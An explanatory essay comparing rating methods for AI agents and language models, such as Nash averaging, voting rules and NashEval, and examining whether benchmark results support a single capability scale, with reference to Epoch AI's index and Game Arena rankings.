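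Nash averaging also discards a lot of information when there is a clear winner. In the 55%, 55% and 95% table, player 1 gets all the weight, as it should. Nash averaging then measures players 2 and 3 only against player 1, so they tie at −0.2, although player 2 beats player 3 in 95% of their games.

### Agents against tasks

The same method works for a table of agents' scores on tasks. One player picks agents to maximize the score, and the other picks tasks to minimize it. An agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks, which consists of tasks that are hard for the best agents.

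In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. They rescaled the scores in each game to run from 0 to 1. Learning programs had seemed better than people on average, but with this method the human tied with the best of them. Balduzzi and colleagues suggested that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

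Every agent with a positive weight ties for first place by construction, so the tie is less striking than it sounds. The result shows that on some mixture of the 54 games, no program beat the human on average. This applies to the programs of that period. In 2020, the developers of a later program, Agent57, announced that it had outperformed the human benchmark.

### Alpha-Rank and ratings for language models

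Nash equilibria are hard to compute in games with more than two players or without strictly opposed interests. Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed alpha-Rank in 2019 partly for this reason. It models a population in which everyone plays the same strategy until a newcomer tries another one. If the newcomer's strategy does better, it tends to take over, and a parameter called alpha sets how strongly success affects its chance of doing so. A strategy's score is the share of time the population spends playing it in the long run.

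With a very high alpha, only who beats whom matters, so C's small advantage over A counts as much as the two large ones. A population of As is replaced by Cs, then Bs, then As again, and spends a third of its time on each.

Adding a copy of a strategy can also change Alpha-Rank's ranking. With a second copy of C, two strategies can displace A, so the population leaves A sooner, and from either copy it moves to B. The long-run shares become 20% for A, 40% for B and 20% for each copy of C. B now ranks first, as it does in Elo, even though the results among A, B and C haven't changed.

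In 2025, Liu and colleagues extended equilibrium ratings to language models. They treat evaluation as a game with three players, one who chooses prompts and two who choose competing models, and look for equilibria that stay the same when prompts or models are duplicated. Nash averaging has the same aim, but a table of agents and tasks can't directly represent a vote between two answers, because the vote depends on a prompt and two models.

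For the Werewolf games on Kaggle Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a game-theoretic evaluation that splits a model's skill into contributions from four roles: werewolf, seer, doctor and ordinary villager. They chose this because a raw win rate mixes skill with luck in which roles a model is assigned. It also preserves distinctions that a single rating would lose, such as whether a model is better at deceiving or at spotting deception.

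### Tasks as voters

Elections pose a similar problem, since they have to combine rankings from voters who disagree. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores on it. When agents play one another, each match is a vote. Only the order within a task counts, so scores in different units, such as seconds and points, never have to be compared.

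A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in head-to-head votes. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with three athletes in five events. C finishes ahead of A in most events and ahead of B in most events, so C is the Condorcet winner. Elo nevertheless gives A and C the same rating, because A beats B more often than C does.

There may be no Condorcet winner, since majorities can form cycles across tasks. Voting methods differ mainly in what they do then.

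Ranked pairs sorts the head-to-head results from the widest margin to the narrowest. It accepts each result in turn unless that result would complete a cycle with those already accepted. For A, B and C, it accepts A over B and B over C, both at 73%, and then rejects C over A, at 60%, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. Adding a copy of C doesn't change this order, because both copies end up below B.

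Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) gives each agent a number and adjusts the numbers to reduce how often the ranking contradicts a vote. A simple count of contradictions changes in jumps, so SCO uses a smoothed count that it can lower in small steps. Elo penalises a contradiction more heavily the more confident its prediction was. This difference affects the ranking in the table where player 1 beats both of the others 60% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. With 100 games per pair, the order 1, 2, 3 contradicts 85 results, while Elo's order, 2, 1, 3, contradicts 105. The best setting of SCO always puts a Condorcet winner, a player who beats each of the others more often than not, first if there is one, so it would choose player 1.

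SCO still gives each agent a single number, so, like Elo, it can't represent a cycle. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used it alongside alpha-Rank to compare search algorithms, some of them written by language models, across more than 400 games. They describe SCO as resolving cycles without assuming transitivity. It does produce a ranking when there are cycles, but that ranking must contradict at least one pairwise majority in each cycle.

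The third method, maximal lotteries, keeps the cycle visible. Two people each choose an agent or a mixture of agents, and the payoff is the number of votes for one choice minus the number for the other. The result is again an equilibrium mixture. If A, B and C play equally often, their weights are 0.412, 0.176 and 0.412, nearly the same as in Nash averaging. The weights differ slightly because maximal lotteries use vote margins and Nash averaging uses log-odds. The two methods are almost the same when agents compete against each other, but they differ a great deal when there are separate tasks, because in maximal lotteries both sides choose agents and every task's vote still counts.

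To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat, much as in Nash clustering. They applied this to AgentBench, which tests 25 language models on eight tasks, and got 17 levels, with GPT-4 alone at the top. Two older models, text-davinci-002 and text-bison-001, had overall scores only 0.07 apart but landed on different levels because the first was ahead on more tasks. With only eight tasks, though, a single one can decide such a difference.

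### What voting rules guarantee

The appeal of voting methods is that theorists have worked out which guarantees each one offers. Lanctot and colleagues consider three of them:

| | Puts a Condorcet winner first | Unaffected by clones of an agent | Agrees when two sets of tasks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (points for each place) | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland (number of opponents beaten) | Yes | No | No |
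| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column means that an agent that wins on each of two separate sets of tasks also wins on both sets together. No method that always names a single winner can guarantee this and also put a Condorcet winner first. Maximal lotteries can do both because they may return probabilities instead. Lanctot and colleagues prefer them for this reason, but an evaluator who needs one model to deploy still has to pick one at random or choose some other way.

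Votes don't record margins, so these methods can't estimate how likely one agent is to beat another, but they can still predict an order. Lanctot and colleagues tested this on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, played by 52,958 people. They ranked the players using most of the games, then counted how many pairs of players in the other 3,000 games finished in the opposite order to the ranking. Over 50 random splits, Copeland did best, significantly better than Elo. Approval voting, in which each game counts as a vote for its top two or three finishers, also beat Elo, but the Borda count did worse.

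Lanctot and colleagues suggest that Copeland did well because it doesn't have to predict winning chances. Sparse data may be another reason. The average person played about four games, and fewer than one pair in 2,000 can have met. If pairs who never met count as ties, Copeland leaves anyone with only a few games near the middle of the ranking, while Elo may put them at an extreme after one good or bad result. The test therefore doesn't show that Copeland would beat Elo among players with long records.

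### The dispute over Nash averaging

Lanctot and colleagues make three objections to Nash averaging and support each by running the method on real data. The first is that it needs comparable scores. On raw Atari scores, it would put all its weight on a skiing game because scores there run below −10,000. Rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 removes that problem, but the choice of rescaling also affects the result.

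Their second objection is that it gives most tasks no weight. With eight agents and 54 games, the equilibrium gave weight to only four games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. Four agents tied for first, including Rainbow, which beats each of the others on a majority of the 54 games and came first under all nine voting methods they tried. On AgentBench, an online shopping task got 86.5% of the weight and a household task got the rest. GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5-turbo, although GPT-4 was first on every task except one.

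The same is true of other datasets. Unless there are exact ties, the equilibrium of such a game gives weight to equal numbers of tasks and agents. With eight agents, it can therefore give weight to at most eight tasks, however many the evaluator has collected.

The third objection is that the equilibrium depends on which agents are included. When Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a program that plays at random, the equilibrium again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout remained from the previous four. Montezuma's Revenge went from no weight to 40%. The human joined the tie for first place, and one of the programs dropped out of it. Under the voting methods, the order of the original eight agents hardly changed.

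Balduzzi and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2018. They called Nash averaging "a harsh master" and warned that it takes control away from the user and is only as good as the selection of agents and tasks. But their original argument also partly answers the second objection, because Nash averaging is designed to ignore repeated tasks. If forty of the 54 games test nearly the same skill, a method that weights all games equally will rank agents mostly by that skill.

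Unlike Nash averaging, voting methods are affected by duplicate tasks, because each copy adds a vote. Lanctot and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since an evaluator can give an important task more weight by counting it several times. This works if the evaluator knows which tasks matter and which are redundant. In a large collection that nobody has sorted, redundant tasks can still skew the ranking, which is the problem Nash averaging was meant to address.

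The sensitivity to the choice of agents is harder to defend. A new agent can reveal that a task distinguishes between agents, so some change in the ratings is reasonable, but a published rating is difficult to use if it depends so much on which other agents were included. Nash averaging seems better suited to finding the tasks on which the leading agents can still be beaten than to producing a leaderboard.

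### Ratings that depend on context

Instead of a single ranking, language models can have a separate one for each kind of prompt or user. The simplest version fits Bradley-Terry ratings that vary with the prompt. These ratings can show that one model is better at mathematics and another at writing, but they are still transitive for any given prompt.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) presents NashEval, a method that predicts an equilibrium mixture of models for each context and treats every model with a positive weight as a winner. This allows for cycles that arise because users disagree, even when each user's preferences are consistent.

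The main difficulty is missing data, because a user who sees two answers gives no information about the other models on that prompt. NashEval first trains a model to predict the missing preferences. Where the log contains a real comparison, it divides the difference between the actual and predicted results by the chance of that comparison appearing, so rare comparisons count for more. If the method takes a simple average over the sets of models on offer, the remaining bias is roughly the error in the predicted preferences multiplied by the error in the estimated chances, so errors of 10% in each leave a bias of about 1%.

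This correction assumes that every comparison had some chance of appearing, and that whether it appeared didn't depend on the result. A company that withdraws a model after a run of poor votes would violate the second assumption.

NashEval also adds a penalty for concentrating the weight on few models. This ensures a single equilibrium that changes smoothly with the preferences, which removes the jump that moved B from a tie to −1.0. However, clones can affect the result again. A penalty on squared weights is smaller when several copies share the same total weight.

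Ma and colleagues tested the method on two sets of data, with three judges supplying the preferences. The first has ten language models and 8,742 prompts. The second has five driving programs in 256 traffic settings. The measure below is exploitability, which here is the average margin by which the best possible reply beats the predicted mixture, so lower is better:

| | Language models | Driving programs |
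|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Bradley-Terry by context, with a correction for missing data | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| Bradley-Terry by context, without it | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

NashEval does best for both driving programs and language models, but its lead is small for language models, where all the methods do badly. A margin of 0.38 means losing 69% to 31% when there are no ties. On a measure of how well its list of winners matched the true one, NashEval scored 0.30 out of 1 for language models and 0.71 for driving programs.

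In Ma and colleagues' own results for language models, the uncorrected Bradley-Terry method beats NashEval by 0.014, with a reported uncertainty of 0.003. This contradicts their claim that NashEval is preferred to all its competitors head to head. This can happen because a less exploitable method can still lose to a particular rival.

In simulations with a single judge, and therefore no cycles, NashEval did about as well as the corrected Bradley-Terry method. It did better with three or five judges who disagreed. So NashEval is worth the extra complexity only if users disagree enough to create cycles, and an evaluator should check for that first.

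### Choosing which matches to run

Every comparison costs money, and an evaluator can also reduce the number needed by choosing each one well. In their 2026 paper on active evaluation, Lanctot and colleagues ran each method for 10,000 rounds. In each round, the method selected a task and two agents, received the two scores and updated its ranking.

Most of the methods, including Elo and SCO, picked tasks and agents at random, which kept the schedule even and protected Elo from one of its main faults. One method instead estimated how the agents rank on each task, looked for a small set of tasks that represented the various rankings in proportion, and drew 95% of its comparisons from that set.

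In simulations with eight agents and 50 tasks, choosing tasks carefully helped when the tasks disagreed strongly. The representative method's average error in finding and ordering the top three was 0.037, compared with 0.050 for Elo and 0.063 for SCO. When the tasks mostly agreed, plain averaging of the scores was better than all three, with an error of 0.003. On the real Atari scores, the representative method's error was 0.045, which was higher than Elo's and more than twice SCO's. There is no good reason yet to expect one way of choosing tasks to work best everywhere.

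Nash averaging did badly throughout, with an error of 0.285 in the simulations with strong disagreement and 0.241 on Atari. It concentrates on tasks where agents score poorly, and the order of the agents on those tasks can be very different from their order on the rest. In 15 of the 57 Atari games, at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents are in the opposite order from the overall ranking. However, these experiments put Nash averaging at a disadvantage because it isn't meant to find the consensus they treat as correct.

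### The methods compared

In the table, a clone is an exact copy. "Missing pairings" means pairs of players who have never played each other, or pairs of models that nobody has compared on a given prompt.

| Method | Predicts a given match | Survives clones | Yields a ranking | Copes with missing pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Well, if the game is nearly additive | Only if the game is additive | Yes | Yes, but the schedule affects the ratings |
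| mElo | Yes, including matches in a cycle | No | Yes, but it can have the same errors as Elo's | Yes, with enough games |
| Disc rating | Yes, with enough discs | Not in general | Only if the largest disc is transitive | Yes, with enough games |
| Nash averaging | No | Yes, for agents and tasks | Partly, with ties for first place | No |
| Alpha-Rank | No | No | Partly, since many scores can be close to zero | No |
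| Ranked pairs | Only the likely winner | Yes for agents, no for tasks | Yes | Partly, through shared opponents |
| SCO | Only the likely winner | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | No | Yes for agents, no for tasks | In levels, if repeated | Poorly, since an unplayed pairing counts as even |
| NashEval | Yes, as an average preference in a context | Only approximately | No, only a set of winners for each context | Yes, if every comparison had a chance of appearing |

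## Whether capability fits on one scale

People often call one AI system more capable than another, as though capability were a single quantity like weight. Cycles in games seem to count against this. The argument goes as follows:

1. If strength is one number per agent, and the higher number wins, then "beats" is transitive.
2. Real games contain cycles.
3. So strength in those games is not one number.
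4. What holds of strength in games holds of capability in general.
5. So capability is not one number.

Rating each agent with a single number implies that "beats" is transitive only if the number is used to predict the winner of each match, as an Elo rating is. Other numbers, such as a player's average win rate against a given field or its exploitability, measure strength without predicting individual matches, and are defined whether or not the game has cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves average 50%. These averages are correct, but they can't be used to predict whether rock beats paper. In a game with cycles, no single number per player can predict every pairing, but one can still measure average performance, which is closer to what most people mean by "capable".

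Real games contain cycles, and KataGo's losses to a beginner-level attacker prove it for Go. But the cycles may be too small or too rare to matter for most purposes. For example, plain Elo predicted tennis matches better than a model that allowed for cycles.

The argument is weakest when extended from games to capability in general, because most tasks have no opponent. When a program translates a letter or repairs code, somebody scores the result. If program A's average score is higher than program B's, and B's is higher than program C's, then A's is higher than C's. The extension is more plausible for bargaining, persuasion and computer security, where somebody is working against the agent. Some tasks acquire opponents later. Developers test a spam filter on a fixed set of messages, but once it is in use, senders rewrite their messages to get past it.

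### Several skills, cycles and severe failures

People debating whether capability fits on one scale tend to conflate three claims: that agents have several skills, that their head-to-head results form cycles, and that an agent fails badly in some situations. Any of these can be true without the other two.

Suppose three agents get these scores on three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
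|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agents have different skills, since each is best at a different task. They tie if the tasks have equal weights. If the tasks count for 50%, 30% and 20%, A scores 2.3, C 1.9 and B 1.8. If they count for 20%, 50% and 30%, B comes first with 2.3. The winner depends on the weights, but any fixed weights give each agent a single number, so the result can be a ranking or a tie but not a cycle.

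A majority vote among the tasks gives a different result. B beats A on tasks 2 and 3, C beats B on tasks 1 and 3, and A beats C on tasks 1 and 2, so the three form a cycle. The vote ignores margins, so although B's one-point leads over A on two tasks and two-point deficit on the other cancel out in an average, B wins the vote two to one. If the higher score on one randomly drawn task decided each contest, B would beat A, C would beat B, and A would beat C, each two thirds of the time, and all three would have equal Elo ratings.

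Different skills don't often produce such cycles, though. If three agents are equally good overall and their ranking on each task is random, the chance of a majority cycle is about 6% with three tasks and about 9% with a large number. Both are well below the 25% chance when a coin toss decides each pairwise matchup, and the chance is lower still if one agent is better than the others at most tasks.

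There is no neutral way to turn several skills into a single ranking. Averages and votes can disagree even when there is no cycle. In Lanctot and colleagues' five-event contest, a majority vote picks athlete C, but C only ties with A when the method counts first places or gives points for each place.

A severe failure need not create a cycle either. A translation program could turn one rare phrase into an insult and still rank first because it is better than its rivals in every language. A cycle can also occur without a severe failure. In the invented game from the first section, A, B and C form a cycle, but none of them loses more than 73% of its games to any opponent.

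KataGo's severe failure creates a cycle because an opponent can beat KataGo by triggering that failure, but is otherwise weak enough to lose to players whom KataGo beats.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

The case for a single scale comes mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general ability, *g*, to explain this. Researchers now apply his method to language models, treating the models as the people and the benchmarks as the tests.

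One common method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next. The share of the total variation that this sum accounts for shows how nearly one number describes everybody. If there are *K* tests and every two of them have the same positive correlation *r*, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The formula gives 20% for five unrelated tests and 2.5% for forty. If all the correlations are 0.5, it gives 60% for five tests and 51% for forty. Equally correlated tests therefore look more closely related when there are fewer of them.

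Most analyses of language models find one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, estimated that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance among 77 openly available models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, each of which was strongly related to the factor.

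Ilić and Gignac's one-factor model fitted poorly, so they had to add a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. This factor was weaker than the general one.

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is skill at predicting the next piece of a text. Several of their tests measured such prediction directly, and these mostly formed a factor of their own. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor could underlie all three. The models in the 2023 study also date from June 2021 to January 2023, which makes them older than the systems in most later analyses.

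The number of factors researchers find depends partly on which tests they include, as the *ADELE technical blog* points out about the conflicting results. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has yet done the same for AI, which may need a different set. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* presents its single factor as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which appear to measure the same thing. On that reading, the 75% reflects the benchmarks as much as the models.

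### Release dates and second factors

New models tend to be better than old ones at everything, and this alone makes benchmark scores correlate. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. He started with 19 models scored on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He contrasts this with the 40% to 60% typical of human tests, but his models range from Llama 2 to the reasoning models of late 2024, so the sample is more like a group of children and adults tested together.

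He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores, with release date as the only predictor. Date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance in how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date, so the common factor is more than general progress over time. But models released on the same date still differ in size and training budget, and those differences could move all five scores together.

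Krakauer's second component accounts for 7% of the variance. It separates arithmetic and short programs from science questions and competition mathematics, a contrast he describes as execution against reasoning. When he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor hides, but the average would be close to −0.25 whatever the benchmarks test. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so after it is removed, each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, which forces their correlations to average about −0.25. Only the pattern among the correlations, such as the positive one that remains between MATH and GPQA Diamond, can be informative.

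The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the reasoning models released from September 2024 on, for which the first component's share of the variance drops to 64% on four benchmarks. This figure is based on four models, and Krakauer says the data are too few to confirm a second factor. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component of about 60%. With so few models, neither a low figure nor a high one can show whether the common factor has weakened.

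A larger set of benchmarks gives a smaller first component. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, the first component accounts for about half the variance. By the formula above, the typical correlation between benchmarks is then a little under 0.5. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled each gap using the five most similar models. That may have smoothed away some real differences.

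The second component in this analysis is high for models that are good at office work, operating a computer and running a factory in a video game, but worse at understanding video, judging visual physics puzzles and solving research-level mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. The component was only borderline significant. Krakauer could not have found the same one, because his five benchmarks test neither vision nor computer use. His second component and this one both put difficult mathematics at one end but otherwise have little in common, so there is no agreed second scale to report next to the first.

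### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the common factor into a published number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It combines many benchmarks, 39 at the time of the analysis above. The core of the index is a formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If $\alpha_b$ is 0.1 per index point, a model with a capability of 150 has a predicted score of 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160.

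If all the slopes were equal, this would be the Elo formula with benchmarks as the opponents and the share of correct answers in place of the chance of winning. With different slopes, it matches the disc rating of Bertrand and colleagues when every model has the same consistency and each benchmark has its own. Either way, the formula predicts that a model with a higher index scores higher on every benchmark, so it can't represent a model that is better than another at programming but worse at vision.

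The formula lets Epoch AI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, because overlapping results link all the benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores to get an index. If one number doesn't fully describe each model, the choice of benchmarks affects the index, just as the choice of opponents affects an Elo rating. A model tested mostly on benchmarks it is good at would then get too high an index. This is a real risk because companies choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI tries to reduce it by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards.

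The zero point and units are arbitrary, as in Elo. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its table of record holders, GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June. Their uncertainty intervals, 159.0 to 164.9 and 159.3 to 165.8, overlap almost completely, so it is uncertain which model is more capable even if capability fits on one scale.

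Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small difference is good evidence for a broad common factor. But if scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.73 still means that about 23% of pairs of models change order from one benchmark to the other.

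Epoch AI also warns that the agreement is higher when the models come from a wide range of dates. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance on a benchmark across all models, and specific skills account for the other 20%. If the standard deviation of general ability is half as large among current models, its variance falls from 80 to 20, while the variance from specific skills stays at 20. General ability then accounts for only half the variance among those models. A single scale can therefore be excellent for comparing models from 2023 with models from 2026 but poor for comparing two released in the same month.

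Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and refits each model's capability using only the scores in that domain. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better in mathematics than in other subjects. These indices can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity index. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a high general score is only indirect evidence of skill at cybersecurity.

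The index also leaves out Elo-style leaderboards, because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1. Those leaderboards are based on contests between models, which is where cycles would appear, so a good fit to the remaining benchmarks is not evidence that cycles are rare.

### Why scores rise together

The analysis that introduced "Claudiness" offers two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve many at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

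Psychologists have argued about *g* in similar terms for a century. As Krakauer recounts, some critics accept that human test scores correlate but deny that a single ability causes the correlation. Tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, and a dominant first component is compatible with either explanation.

Epoch AI counts the Claude factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests this, though they might spend as much even if skills transferred well between tasks.

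The distinction affects how far one can trust the scale. In a deep world, an index based on forty benchmarks should also predict performance on a new task. In a contingent world, it predicts well only for tasks that developers have worked on, and a specialised model can fall entirely outside the pattern. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field.

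### Different games, different rankings

Game Arena gives a direct comparison of the same models in several games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that models differ sharply in strength within each game, but not in the same order from one game to another. These are the places of the eight models that played all three games:

| | Chess (11 models) | Poker (10 models) | Werewolf (8 models) |
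|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The table shows how much rankings can differ between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro lost chips at poker even though it had set the record on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, with a score of 153. Newer models have since superseded all of those in the table, so it doesn't show which company is ahead now.

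Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1,089 points above Claude Opus 4.5 in chess, which implies that it would score 99.8% against Claude. But Claude did better in poker, winning about 18 big blinds per 100 hands while Gemini lost about 15. The margins of error are far too small for luck to explain that difference.

Among the ten models that played both chess and poker, the rank correlation between the two games is 0.16. It is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf and 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, with eight models in each comparison. All three are below the 0.73 that Epoch AI found for benchmarks, but with so few models the estimates are imprecise. A 95% interval for the chess and poker figure would run from about −0.5 to 0.7. The models also come from a short period, which lowers correlations for the reason given above.

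Poker results may depend on habits as much as on ability. Gemini 3 Pro raised with only 53% of its hands when it was first to act, while the other models raised with 72% to 98%. With two players at the table, such caution loses chips. A different instruction might have corrected it without making the model more intelligent. The weaker models' illegal moves complicate chess results in a similar way.

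Different rankings in different games are evidence of several skills, but they are not cycles. Comparing each pair of the eight models by which one ranks higher in most of the three games gives a strict order: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini. Averaging their places among the eight gives the same order, except that GPT-5.2 moves from third to first because it does well in all three games. The top of the table therefore depends on how one combines the games, even without a cycle.

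Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plan to combine all their games into one rating based on the Bradley-Terry model. Such a rating could be a useful summary, but it would put a single gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and no single gap can be accurate for both chess and poker.

### Failures that only a chosen opponent exposes

A benchmark score is an average over questions chosen in advance, whereas a hostile opponent studies the agent first and then looks for the situation it handles worst. Two agents can have the same average on every benchmark but very different worst cases.

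Suppose a model has a fault that shows up in one of every 100,000 ordinary questions. A benchmark with 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing one that triggers it. Forty such benchmarks together have a 33% chance, and if one did, the fault would probably cause a single wrong answer among 40,000, which would have no visible effect on a factor analysis or an index. An opponent who knows about the fault and can create the conditions for it will trigger it every time. KataGo had a fault of this kind with ring-shaped groups.

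Factor analysis also can't detect a fault that every model shares, because it measures only the differences between models. If every model fails a question, the question adds nothing to the variance, so a first component that explains 90% or even 100% of the variance is compatible with a shared fault. Models that learn from similar data by similar methods could easily have such faults. The ring attack, for example, worked on several Go programs from different developers, at least when a person adapted it to each one.

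Robustness may itself be part of the common factor, so that models with a higher index also fail less badly under attack, much as KataGo lost less often when it searched more. But a correlation among ordinary benchmarks isn't evidence for this, because those benchmarks aren't designed to find a model's weak points.

To test the common factor, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which developers haven't trained for, and checking whether the results follow the general index. Resistance to a determined attacker could serve as that benchmark. Researchers would give attackers the same time and computing power against models with different index values, and record the worst result for each model. If the worst results improved steadily with the index, a single scale would cover far more than has been shown so far. If models with nearly the same index differed widely,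 resistance to attack would need its own scale. The attackers would have to be new to each model, because KataGo became nearly immune to the original attack but remained vulnerable to the next one.
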